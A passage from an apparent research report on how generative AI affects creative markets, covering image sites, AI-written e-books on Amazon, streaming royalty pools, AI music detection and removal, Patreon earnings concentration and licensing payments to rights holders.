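Both explanations are probably right in different places. DeviantArt, Unsplash and LOFTER had each done something with AI that their artists could object to, whereas NovelAI was an outside product, and the Pixiv pictures that lost bookmarks were already online. The difference matters for earnings because artists who withhold pictures from one site can still sell through another, though their work will be harder to find. Artists sell downloads, characters and commissions on DeviantArt, and games companies look for staff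 there. Lin's only evidence on money is the price of high-resolution downloads by 252 artists, which did not clearly change.

### Who gains by using image generators

About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, and those already on the site posted 55 to 60 percent more works after DreamUp arrived. Newcomers using AI often posted hundreds of works a month, but their works tended to receive fewer downloads each than those of earlier artists. On Pixiv, the established creators most likely to adopt AI had joined recently and posted often. Commercial creators were, if anything, less likely to adopt it.

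Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, asked whether AI helps a few exceptional artists or many ordinary ones. They followed 31,076 digital artists on a hobbyist site from August 2021 to December 2023 and matched AI users with similar non-users. They used software to describe the subject of each picture in words and placed the descriptions in a space where similar ideas lie close together. They counted a picture as novel if its description lay on the outer edge of that space.

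Among the artists who adopted AI, the most inventive tenth made nearly 35 percent of the novel pictures before the tools existed. Their share rose after Midjourney came out in 2022, then fell to about 23 percent by late 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone could download and adapt. Among artists who did not use AI, the top tenth kept more than 30 percent throughout. Zhou and colleagues ranked the artists by their total over the whole period, so they identified the top tenth with hindsight.

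AI users made more novel pictures than artists without AI, mainly because they made more pictures overall. They produced about 2 percent more novel works at their actual output, but about 2 percent fewer when Zhou and colleagues limited them to the same number of pictures as the other artists. The most inventive fifth made 4.4 times as many pictures as the rest. An earlier study by Zhou and Lee, summarised in Boston University's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2025), similarly found that the most novel work became more novel while the average became less so.

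Novelty does not guarantee sales, and hobbyists may behave differently from people who need the money. But sales on the stock marketplace suggest what high output might earn. Someone who pays $10 a month for an image generator and receives $1 per licence must sell ten images a month to cover the subscription. About 24 percent of new images sold before AI entered the open markets, and a fall of five percentage points would reduce that to 19 percent. At that rate, if each successful image sells once, a newcomer would need to upload more than 50 images a month to break even.

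## Books: a larger catalogue and the authors already in it

Artists working without AI posted less on both the stock marketplace and Pixiv after image generators arrived, but on Amazon, authors who were publishing before ChatGPT have released more books than they used to. Releasing more books doesn't necessarily increase their earnings, and two 2026 studies give different impressions of how these authors are doing.

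*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines new e-books of every kind and finds that readers gain a little from AI books and that established authors keep publishing. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines self-published novels and finds that those without any AI text bring in less money per book than they did in 2023.

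### Three million new e-books a year

About 100,000 new English-language e-books appeared on Amazon each month between 2020 and mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. The yearly total rose from 1.29 million in 2022 to 3.08 million in 2025. These counts are approximate because Reimers and Waldfogel took them from Amazon's search pages, which round large results. Growth varied widely by subject. The busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, three times as many romances, and only about a third more titles in literature and fiction.

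To find out how many of the books contained AI text, Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, the detection program used in the experiment on famous authors' styles. The share of flagged books was close to zero until the end of 2022. It averaged 23 percent in 2023, 34 percent in 2024 and 53 percent in 2025.

AI books seem to have added to the usual supply. Subtracting the flagged books leaves about 1.45 million new titles in 2025, slightly more than the total for 2022.

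### How much readers use the new books

Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's quality by the number of people who had rated it by April 2026. Quality here means whatever makes people read a book, so a clumsy thriller can score higher than a fine one if more people read it. They checked the measure against sales estimates for older e-books and found a correlation of about 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after seven months, so ratings are only a rough guide to sales.

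Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so Reimers and Waldfogel projected how many ratings each book would have six years after publication. They based the projections on how much ratings grew for books of each age between two counts, in February and April 2026. If four-month-old books typically have a fifth of the ratings they will have at six years, a four-month-old book with 10 ratings counts as 50. They assigned books without ratings a small number based on how often such books gained their first ratings between the two counts.

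AI books have about 61 percent fewer projected ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their average star rating is 0.2 lower. The gap in projected ratings shrank between 2023 and 2025, although the method may exaggerate this. More of the newest books have no ratings yet, and the method projects the same number of ratings for all unrated books of the same age, whether or not AI wrote them, which makes the two groups look more alike.

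As with cheap recording, a large increase in books that are worse on average can still include some that readers want. Reimers and Waldfogel compared books at the same rank among a month's releases in a category, such as the 100th or the 800th most used. The top 200 were no better in categories where releases grew faster. Below about 600th place, books in a category with 10 percent more releases had about 12 percent more ratings at the same rank. AI has added many moderately popular books without noticeably improving the top-ranked ones.

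### What the gain is worth

Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a nested logit model, a standard method for inferring how much people value products from how many they buy.

The model treats projected ratings as sales and turns them into market shares, assuming every American could buy ten new books a year. It takes a larger share to mean that a book is worth more to readers. A number between 0 and 1, called σ, sets how closely new books compete with one another. Readers who can't get a particular new book almost always do something else if σ is 0, and almost always pick another new book if σ is close to 1. Reimers and Waldfogel used 0.443, a value from their earlier research on book reviews. They then compared the surplus from all of a year's releases with the surplus from the releases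 without AI text.

By this calculation, AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

New books take up only a small part of the market that the model allows for, so the gain depends almost entirely on σ and on h, the share of readership that goes to books without AI text:

gain = h^(−(1−σ)) − 1

A gain of 7.2 percent with σ at 0.443 means that h, the share of readership held by human-written books, is about 88 percent. AI books therefore had only about 12 percent of the readership, although they were more than half of the releases of 2025.

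In the model, authors who don't use AI also lose a share 1 − h^σ of their readership, because some people who read AI books would otherwise have read theirs. The gains in the table below are those Reimers and Waldfogel report, and the losses follow from the model.

| σ | Readers' gain in 2025 | Readership lost by books without AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.8% | 3% |
| 0.443 | 7.2% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 3.2% | 9% |

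If books are close substitutes, readers gain less from extra titles and authors lose more to them. The model assumes a level of displacement, so it can't be used to measure displacement.

The 7.2 percent applies only to the value of books released in 2025. The model counts reading an older novel as doing something else, so it leaves out any readers that authors' older novels lost to AI books. It also leaves out the time readers spend sorting through three million new titles.

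The estimate has changed a great deal since the first version of the paper, in January 2026, when Reimers and Waldfogel put the eventual gain at 25 to 50 percent. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from May, gives 5 percent for releases from 2023 to 2025 and 10 percent at the peak rate of release. Both versions compared books released before and after language models spread. The current figure comes from comparing books with and without detected AI text, a more direct test.

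### Who writes with AI

Reimers and Waldfogel also collected all 479,650 e-books released since 2008 in eight small categories, such as fantasy, female detectives and American travel, to follow authors over time. More than 40 percent of the 2023–2025 books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of books by authors who had published before. Among the previously published authors, those whose books had been less popular were more likely to use AI.

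Differences between authors explain most of the gap in readership. In 2025, AI books in these categories had about 78 percent fewer projected ratings than other books, but the gap was 29 percent when Reimers and Waldfogel compared AI and non-AI books by the same author. That same-author gap was 35 percent in 2023. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the narrowing to better technology, but the change is well within the margin of error.

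Reimers and Waldfogel counted releases by authors who first published between 2010 and 2022 to see whether newcomers had pushed them out. Authors tend to publish less as their careers go on, so they adjusted for years since the first book. Releases were stable from 2020 until mid-2023 and rose above that level from 2024.

Established authors have therefore kept writing, but some image makers seem to have given up making images. This may be because readers of novels follow particular authors and series, whereas someone who needs a picture of a tennis ball rarely cares who took it. The finding doesn't show how much these authors earn, since someone whose sales are falling may publish more often to make up for it.

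### What happened to sales of novels

Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained daily sales figures from one of the five largest publishers. They drew a random sample of self-published genre fiction, such as romance, fantasy and crime, released between January 2023 and March 2026. They excluded titles that hardly sold and ran the full texts of the remaining 14,419 books through Pangram.

The table groups the books by how much of their text Pangram flagged and shows each group's share during the launch period (advance orders and the first 90 days on sale).

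| AI text in the book | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Best-selling 1 percent of titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 71.4% |
| Up to a quarter | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17.9% |
| More than a quarter | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10.7% |

Books with more than a quarter AI text, called AI-heavy below, make up a smaller share of sales than of titles. But a tenth of the most successful titles are AI-heavy, so these books vary enough in quality to include some hits. The AI-heavy share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in spring 2026.

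For each genre and week, Chakrabarty and colleagues listed the 25 books in their sample with the best Amazon sales rank. The share of these places held by AI-heavy books rose from 1 percent in early 2023 to 23 percent in spring 2026, while the share held by books without AI text fell from 91 to 60 percent. Amazon's own bestseller lists would look different, because the sample leaves out nearly all traditionally published books and everything released before 2023.

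Buyers mostly can't tell which books contain AI-generated text. Amazon requires authors to tell it when they use such text but doesn't tell customers, and none of the 14,419 books disclosed AI use. Readers who would pay extra for a human author so have no reliable way to find one.

### Does the market have too many books for its revenue?

The most widely quoted result is that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*, presents the gap as a sign of falling revenue per book. This gap is weak evidence of dilution because the sample contains no books from before 2023, so the first quarter includes only new titles and later quarters include more and more old ones.

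Suppose 100 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $200 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, 13 times as many novels are on sale, but quarterly revenue has grown only 3.4-fold, from $100,000 to $340,000. Average revenue per novel has fallen from $1,000 to about $260, although nobody has used AI and new novels earn as much as ever.

A fairer test compares books over the same launch period. The table shows average launch revenue, before Amazon takes its share, for titles that sold at least one copy.

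| Released in | No AI text | AI-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $23,877 | $5,776 |
| 2024 | $24,316 | $11,135 |
| 2025 | $19,739 | $11,576 |
| January to March 2026 | $15,524 | $11,487 |

The average book without AI text earned 17 percent less in 2025 than in 2023, because it sold 27 percent fewer copies, though revenue per copy rose by 14 percent. AI-heavy books earned twice as much as before, which supports Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that the gap is closing. The fall among books without AI text is the study's best evidence of dilution, because adding poorly selling AI books to the catalogue can't by itself lower the average for the others.

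Median launch revenue for books without AI text fell by only 5 percent, from $6,640 to $6,334, much less than the average did. Most of the loss was therefore among books that sold better than the median. The loss extended beyond a few bestsellers, since the average still fell by 16 percent when Chakrabarty and colleagues capped the highest and lowest 1 percent of the figures.

The decline was larger in genres where AI-heavy books had done well.

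| Genre | AI-heavy share of top-25 places, early 2026 | Change in launch revenue per book without AI text, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | 6% | +35% |
| Sports romance | 13% | −19% |
| General romance | 16% | −8% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | 16% | −4% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | 20% | −36% |
| General and contemporary fiction | 22% | −38% |
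| Crime and suspense romance | 24% | −35% |
| Mystery, thriller and crime | 34% | −37% |

In the four genres where AI-heavy books held a fifth or more of the top places, books without AI text lost more than a third of their launch revenue. Losses were smaller in the other four genres, and revenue rose in fantasy. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the causation could also run the other way, because weak sales of human-written books leave more top places open to AI-heavy ones. With only eight genres, a change in fashion in one or two of them could also strongly affect the pattern.

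Chakrabarty and colleagues also grouped the data by genre and month. Books without AI text held 88 percent of the top-25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest and 63 percent where they were most common. Some of that drop would have happened even if AI-heavy books had been no better or worse than the rest, because their share of titles was less than 1 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the last.

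### The effect of Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets members read any participating e-book at no extra charge and pays authors from a shared pool. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared genres in which many titles take part with genres in which few do. In both, books without AI text had a larger share of sales than AI-heavy books, but their lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller where participation was high. The result for revenue was almost the same.

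Subscribers pay nothing extra for another novel, so they spend only time on an adequate AI book, as with the free machine product in the Rosen illustration. This would explain why AI books do better among subscribers. However, the comparison covers only six genres, which may differ in other ways, such as how many books their readers read in a month.

The sales data don't separate borrowed copies from purchases. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied all copies by the consumer price, so their revenue figures may count a borrowed book as a sale. An author's actual income from borrowed books could be quite different.

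### Prolific producers and high earners

Some people now publish more books than was hardly ever possible before. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has 445 books on sale. ChatGPT wrote all of them, and some have never sold a copy. The romance novelist Coral Hart published more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, roughly 250 per title. Hart told *The Guardian* that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Amazon limits authors to three uploads a day, which still allows more than a thousand books a year.

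Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 bylines, or author names, that had released an AI-heavy book, and only 38 percent published faster afterward. Among the 374 that had already published at least one book in the sample, average output stayed the same, at about 0.31 sampled books a month. The study gives more prominence to a group of 385 bylines, three-quarters of which raised their output. But that group includes only bylines that went on to release more AI-heavy books, so it leaves out everyone who tried AI once and stopped.

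Earnings from AI-heavy books were concentrated. Among the 466 bylines that Chakrabarty and colleagues could follow for a full year, the top 15 received 35 percent of the $25.5 million in revenue. The highest earner took in $1.7 million from eight books, and the best-selling title brought in $643,000 from about 80,000 copies. The top 15 had about six books each in the sample, so their high earnings seem to have come more from a few successful titles than from publishing many books. One person may use several pen names, which would make the true concentration higher. The study has no matching figures for authors who don't use AI, so it can't show whether AI has changed the share going to top earners.

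The top-earning AI-heavy books shared more rare phrases with earlier books than top-earning books without AI text or prize-winning novels did. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five books in Google's collection and nowhere in a very large sample of web pages. Such phrases made up 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books without AI text, and 19 percent in prize-winning novels. This measures overlap with earlier books in general and can't show that a book copied any particular one.

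### Why the studies disagree about displacement

The two studies use the same detection program and similar dates, but they measure different things.

| | Reimers and Waldfogel | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Books | New e-books of all kinds | Self-published genre fiction with at least some sales |
| Text they checked for AI | 1,000-word preview | Full text |
| Measure of success | Number of ratings | Copies sold and revenue |
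| Test of displacement | Releases by earlier authors | Revenue per book without AI text |
| Result | Releases rose from 2024 | Revenue per book fell 17% from 2023 to 2025 |

Both results can be true of the same author. If revenue per book falls by 17 percent, an author who releases 21 percent more books earns about the same as before. That author is still publishing, as Reimers and Waldfogel found, and earns less from each book, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found. The author also works more for the same money, unless each book now takes less time to write.

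Reimers and Waldfogel found that ratings of books without AI text stayed roughly constant, which seems harder to reconcile with falling revenue. But they averaged the logarithms of ratings, which gives a lot of weight to the many books with few readers, so a decline among better-selling books would barely change the average. The almost unchanged median in the sales data fits this explanation.

The results also depend on which books each study includes. Reimers and Waldfogel counted obscure titles that the sales study excluded, which partly explains why AI text appears in half of their 2025 releases while AI-heavy books make up only a fifth of the sales study's novels. Reimers and Waldfogel's test of displacement covers eight small categories. About half are nonfiction, and another is fantasy, the only genre in which Chakrabarty and colleagues found that books without AI text earned more.

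The same book can also be classified differently depending on whether a study checks its preview or its full text. A novel whose author wrote the opening chapters and left the rest to a chatbot will usually count as human if only the preview is checked. In the full-text study, a single flagged passage takes a book out of the group without AI text. Pangram's maker reports that the program wrongly flags 0.04 percent of human texts. If a novel contains 200 separate passages and errors occur independently, about 8 percent of entirely human novels would have at least one flagged passage and be counted as containing a little AI text.

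Missed AI text is a more serious worry, because poorly selling AI books that pass as human would lower the average for human authors, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated that AI books would have to make up a third of the apparently human novels of 2025 to explain the whole fall, if the missed books earned as much as the detected ones. Pangram's maker reports a miss rate of only 0.14 percent. The program did miss 97 percent of excerpts from fine-tuned models in the earlier experiment on famous authors' styles, but probably few self-publishers fine-tune a model, and books good enough to pass as expert work should not sell especially badly.

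New authors could explain more of the fall. Chakrabarty and colleagues separated books by the amount of AI text but not by the author's experience. If first novels made up a larger share of human-written novels in 2025 than in 2023, average revenue would fall even if every established author earned as much as before. Neither study tracks the same authors' income from year to year, which would settle this. Both also lack a comparable market that AI books never entered, so they cannot rule out that readers' tastes changed or that self-publishing would have become more crowded anyway.

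The sales study includes almost no traditionally published novelists, and Reimers and Waldfogel don't report results for them separately, so it provides little evidence about the biggest stars in fiction. It is most informative about self-published authors who sell reasonably well, and their books seem to be earning less.

Dilution has become important in American copyright law because courts consider harm to the market for the copied work when deciding whether unlicensed copying is "fair use". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on books, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered no evidence of such harm, but he suggested that proof of dilution could decide later cases. Plaintiffs now make the dilution argument against OpenAI. Kang (2026) writes in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* that the argument is contrary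 to copyright principles, and Sag (2026) calls the harm speculative in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*.

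## Streaming royalties, subscriptions and licensing money

Music streaming services pay musicians from a shared pool, as Kindle Unlimited does with authors, so a musician can lose income to AI songs without losing any listeners.

### How a pool divides the money

From each month's pool, a rights holder, usually a record label or a distributor that uploads songs for independent musicians, receives

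payment = pool × (rights holder's streams ÷ all streams)

and passes on whatever share the musician's contract provides. The number of tracks in the catalogue does not appear in the formula, so a million songs that nobody plays cost other musicians nothing.

Suppose the royalty pool is $10 million and subscribers play 1 billion streams. One musician's songs account for 1 million of those streams and bring in $10,000. AI tracks then grow to half of all uploads but only 1 percent of streams. Their uploaders collect $100,000, and if the loss falls evenly on everyone else, the musician's songs bring in $9,900. If AI tracks reach 10 percent of streams, their uploaders collect $1 million and the musician's songs bring in $9,000. A star whose songs used to bring in $1 million loses $100,000, and a hobbyist whose songs brought in $10 loses $1. Stars lose the most money, but everyone loses the same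 10 percent, so the top 1 percent's share of what human musicians earn stays the same.

The loss is uneven if AI replaces one kind of music. Suppose background music for sleeping and studying accounts for 200 million of the billion streams, and ordinary songs for the other 800 million. AI tracks could reach 10 percent of streams because people switch to them from human background music, or because people play them when they used to play nothing, which would raise total streams to 1.11 billion. The last column shows what happens if people switch but the service pays nothing for AI tracks and divides the whole pool among human ones.

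| Money received | No AI music | AI replaces background music | AI adds extra listening | AI replaces background music but earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary songs | $8.0 million | $8.0 million | $7.2 million | $8.9 million |
| Human background music | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.8 million | $1.1 million |
| AI uploaders | 0 | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | 0 |

Extra listening costs singers money because subscribers pay the same fee however long they listen. If streaming services don't pay for AI tracks, singers earn more than they did before AI arrived, but makers of background music still lose 44 percent of their income because they have lost their listeners.

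### How much AI music people upload and play

The French service Deezer has used software to detect AI music since the beginning of 2025. By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, according to the company press release *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, and it excludes fraudulent streams from royalty payments.

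If the 85 percent figure still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. The musician in the example above, whose songs brought in $10,000, would lose $15 to $45. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies and so has a reason to stress the number of uploads, but Apple Music's figures are similar. Fully AI-generated tracks reportedly make up about a third of Apple Music's monthly uploads and less than 0.5 percent of its listening (Barmack 2026, *Apple Music's Big AI Test*).

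Streaming fraud is profitable because AI can write songs cheaply and bots can play them cheaply. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a musician with collecting more than $10 million by having bots play hundreds of thousands of AI songs. The indictment described 1,040 accounts that each played about 636 songs a day, which would bring in about $1.2 million a year at half a cent a stream. Spreading the plays over so many songs kept any single one from attracting attention. The money came out of shared royalty pools, which left less for other musicians.

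Services also limit genuine listening to AI music. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so they rarely get the early plays that led to more plays in the Music Lab experiment. AI music's small share of streams is therefore weak evidence of what people would choose if services treated all songs alike. In a blind test that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of participants could not tell two AI songs from a human one.

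Many listeners already have some AI music without knowing it. Of the roughly 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57 percent had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists, according to *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026). In the survey itself, which covered eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. The two figures describe different groups of people, and one AI track in a library of hundreds of songs adds very little to AI's share of streams.

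### What services do about AI music

Streaming services disagree about whether AI tracks should earn royalties. The table combines Houghton's (2026) comparison in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* with the services' own announcements.

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Uploaders' disclosures and its own review of artist profiles | No recommendations for AI personas, but normal royalties on legitimate streams |
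| Apple Music | Disclosures by labels and distributors | "Made With AI" labels, due by the end of 2026 |
| Deezer | Detection software | No recommendations, and no royalties on fraudulent streams |
| Tidal | Detection software | No royalties on fully AI-generated tracks |

Since July 2026 Deezer has also deleted AI tracks that people promote with fake plays and AI tracks that nobody has played for six months, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. Houghton reports that Spotify has removed more than 75 million tracks in a year and kept another 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of its recommendations. Spotify is targeting spam and fraud, so these figures don't measure the amount of AI music.

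AI labels could help musicians earn a premium for human-made music, but the current ones leave gaps. Apple requires a tag wherever AI created a "material portion" of a track, but it relies on the people who supply the music to disclose this (Mendes, 2026, *Apple Music will soon get visible labels for AI-generated content*). Spotify's "AI Persona" badge covers the artist's public identity, not how the music was made, so a real singer who releases AI-generated songs would not get one (NPR, 2026, *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists*).

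### Minimum streams and bonuses for professionals

Some services have changed the pool formula. Since 2024 Spotify has paid recording royalties only for tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. At a third of a cent per stream, a track just below the threshold loses about $3 a year. Spotify said at the time that tracks above the threshold already had 99.5 percent of streams, so the rule raises payments to those tracks by only about half a percent.

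Because the threshold applies to each track, a musician with 9,000 streams of one song still earns about $30, while a musician with 900 streams of each of ten songs earns nothing.

The rule affects bulk uploaders more. Ten thousand AI tracks with 500 streams each would have earned about $16,700 before it and now earn nothing. But a fraudster using bots can concentrate the same plays on half as many tracks and collect the full amount, though each track is then easier to notice.

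Deezer favours professional musicians more directly. Under a system it introduced with Universal Music Group in 2023, a stream counts double if the artist has at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 different listeners. It counts double again if the listener chose the song deliberately, for example by searching for it.

Suppose artists who qualify have 80 percent of streams and everyone else has 20 percent. The first bonus alone counts the qualifying artists' streams twice, which raises their share of the pool from 80 to 89 percent (160 of 180). Their income rises by 11 percent, whether they are stars or only just qualify, and everyone else's falls by 44 percent. The bonus moves money from the tail to the middle and the top. It also makes fraud more expensive, because a fraudster must imitate 500 listeners for each artist name.

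### What Spotify says it pays out

Spotify publishes a yearly count of artists by how much their music generated on the service. These are company data, and they measure payments before labels, publishers and distributors take their share. Spotify's count for 2023, a year in which it paid out more than $9 billion, was:

| Music generated at least | Number of artists |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 66,000 |
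| $100,000 | 11,600 |
| $1 million | 1,250 |

The top 1,250 artists received at least $1.25 billion, or 14 percent of the total payout. If earnings follow a power law between each pair of thresholds, artists who earned between $10,000 and $1 million received about $4.2 billion. That leaves $4.8 billion, about half of the payout, for the top 1,250 and everyone below $10,000 combined, so the top 1,250 received at most that amount.

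The counts also give an estimate of the power-law exponent z. There are 10.8 percent as many artists above $1 million as above $100,000, so z is about 0.97 over that range. Between $10,000 and $100,000 it is about 0.75, so the data do not follow a single power law. Both values are far lower than the 2.5 that Newman's figures imply for American bestsellers.

Spotify's counts of high earners grow every year, which can happen simply because the total royalty pool grows. Between 2022 and 2023, the number of artists above $1 million rose 18 percent, from 1,060 to 1,250. When the power-law exponent z is close to 1, a 10 percent larger pool puts about 10 percent more artists above any fixed threshold, even if nobody's share changes. The pool grew by more than 10 percent that year, which probably explains most of the increase.

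### Background and production music

Commodity creative work in music includes the tracks on sleep and study playlists, as well as production music, which libraries license for videos, advertisements and shops. Streaming figures miss most of the losses AI could cause in production music, because a video maker who generates a soundtrack does not upload it to Deezer. The lost sale shows up only in the library's accounts. When their music is used on television, composers usually earn a royalty from each broadcast as well as a licence fee, so they lose both if a generated track replaces theirs.

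These composers have little of the protection that singers have. They seldom have fans who would search for them by name, and Deezer's bonus for deliberately chosen songs does little for music that people leave playing while they sleep. In the example above, human background music also loses the most on a service that divides its pool by streams.

### What collecting societies predicted

CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for composers and songwriters, published a forecast with the consultancy PMP Strategy in December 2024. They estimated that nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion in that year, as Wendel notes.

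PMP Strategy started with a projection of the market for AI-generated music and film, then estimated how much of that output would replace human work and how much creators would lose because AI companies train on their work without paying. It forecast that by 2028 AI music would account for about 20 percent of streaming services' revenue and about 60 percent of music libraries' revenue. The share is higher for libraries because AI can more easily replace commodity work.

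The German and French societies GEMA and SACEM had published a similar forecast in January 2024. The consultancy Goldmedia surveyed more than 15,000 of their members, combined the answers with market projections, and concluded that 27 percent of creators' revenue was at risk by 2028. Both forecasts depend on assumptions about how much AI output would replace human work, which nobody could check at the time. The societies also stood to benefit from high estimates, because they were asking governments to make AI companies pay for training.

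AI music's share of streaming is still well below the forecast 20 percent. With about two years to go, AI tracks account for 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, so their share would have to grow 7 to 20 times to reach the forecast. Counting only genuine listening, it would have to grow at least 44 times. The gap is partly due to streaming services' decisions not to recommend AI music, and changing those rules could close some of it. The streaming figures can't be used to test the forecast for music libraries, which is more plausible than the one for streaming.

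Total revenue is a poor test of how much of creators' income is "at risk" from AI, because the term means a loss compared with what they would otherwise have earned. Recorded-music revenue worldwide grew by 4.8 percent in 2024, according to the industry federation IFPI, but it might have grown faster without AI. If creators' revenue would have grown by 30 percent and AI reduced the resulting total by 24 percent, it would end up about where it started. Musicians' own reports of their incomes have the same limitation.

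### Subscriptions on Patreon

Fans on Patreon pay creators directly every month, so there is no shared royalty pool for AI content to dilute. Creators must still find those fans elsewhere, because Patreon does little to help people discover new creators. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* uses Patreon earnings to study how unequally attention is spread on the platforms where creators find their audience. The researchers bought monthly earnings data from Patreon for March 2018, March 2021 and March 2024, and kept creators who earned more than $10 and linked to at most one social media platform.

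Researchers found that creators' earnings follow a power law with a density exponent, α, of about 2. This exponent describes how quickly the number of creators at a given income falls as income rises. It is one higher than the exponent z in the formula for top shares, so z is about 1.

Mistaking the researchers' figure of 2 for the tail exponent z would make Patreon look far more equal than it is. With z = 2, the top 1 percent of creators receive 10 percent of the money. With z = 1, the second-highest earner makes about half as much as the highest, the third a third as much, and so on, so among 10,000 creators the top 1 percent receive about 53 percent. The researchers compare their 2 with an exponent of 1.5 for income from capital. But 1.5 is a typical tail exponent for wealth, and if they meant that figure, Patreon earnings are even more concentrated than wealth.

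| Where creators find their audience | α in 2024 | z in 2024 | Median monthly earnings, 2021 | Median monthly earnings, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1.80 | 0.80 | $53 | $43 |
| Instagram | 1.84 | 0.84 | $69 | $53 |
| Twitch | 1.93 | 0.93 | $48 | $42 |
| Facebook | 1.94 | 0.94 | $52 | $44 |
| Patreon only | 2.24 | 1.24 | $63 | $55 |
| Twitter/X | 2.35 | 1.35 | $77 | $72 |

Earnings became more concentrated over the period among creators on YouTube, Instagram, Twitch and Facebook. The largest change was on Instagram, where the power-law exponent α, which falls as concentration rises, went from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. The 2024 figure varies with the estimation method. On Twitter/X, concentration fell between 2021 and 2024. The power law fits earnings above $26 to $70 a month on most platforms, but only those above about $2,100 a month on Twitter/X.

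The typical creator earned less in 2024 than in 2021 on every platform. Newcomers may explain this, because the number of YouTube creators in the data more than doubled and new creators usually earn little. The pandemic may also have raised earnings in 2021, since people spent unusual amounts of time online that March.

About a third of creators hide what they earn, and high earners do so more often. The researchers estimated the missing figures mainly from the number of paying members. The estimates were off by $81 a month on average, which is more than the typical creator earns, though this error matters less for the distribution of earnings among top creators.

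The researchers suggest that recommendation algorithms increasingly favour creators who are already popular, but they cannot separate this effect from changes in who joins each platform or how willing each audience is to pay. Only the 2024 data come from after ChatGPT's release, so the study can't show whether generative AI contributed.

### Who receives licensing money from AI companies

AI companies have begun to pay for the work they use. Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music Group settled with Suno a month later. Both settlements included licences for new products. The companies did not disclose the amounts, and what musicians receive depends on private terms and on how each label divides its income.

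The rule for dividing the money matters as much as the total. If a label receives $50 million for a catalogue of 1 million recordings with 100 billion streams, an equal split pays $50 per recording. A split by streams repeats the inequality of the streaming pool, paying $50,000 to a hit with 0.1 percent of the streams and 50 cents to a recording with 1,000 streams.

The artist then gets only the contractual share, and may get no cash if they have not yet earned back an advance. Most session musicians who played on the recording for a fee have no claim on later income unless a union agreement or contract gives them one.

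Some book deals pay a flat amount per title, however well known the author is. In 2024 HarperCollins offered authors of selected nonfiction books $2,500 per title to let an AI company train on the books for three years, with the same amount going to the publisher.

News publishers face a harder version of the problem, because many of them report the same facts. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace in which an AI search engine pays publishers for the facts and comments in its answers. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which announced such a marketplace in February 2026. They took 1,974 questions about the war between Iran and the United States that people had asked a search engine during one hour in June 2026, and used a language model to split news articles into separate facts and comments.

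On average, 22 publishers carried each fact or comment that the answers cited. The researchers compared two ways of dividing the payment for each item. An equal split pays the same amount to every publisher that carried it, while a first-publication rule, meant to reward original reporting, pays everything to whoever published it first.

| | Equal split | First publisher takes all |
|---|---|---|
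| Share of money going to the top 10 publishers | 23.2% | 34.6% |
| Share going to the top 50 publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Publishers that receive nothing | None | 34.6% |

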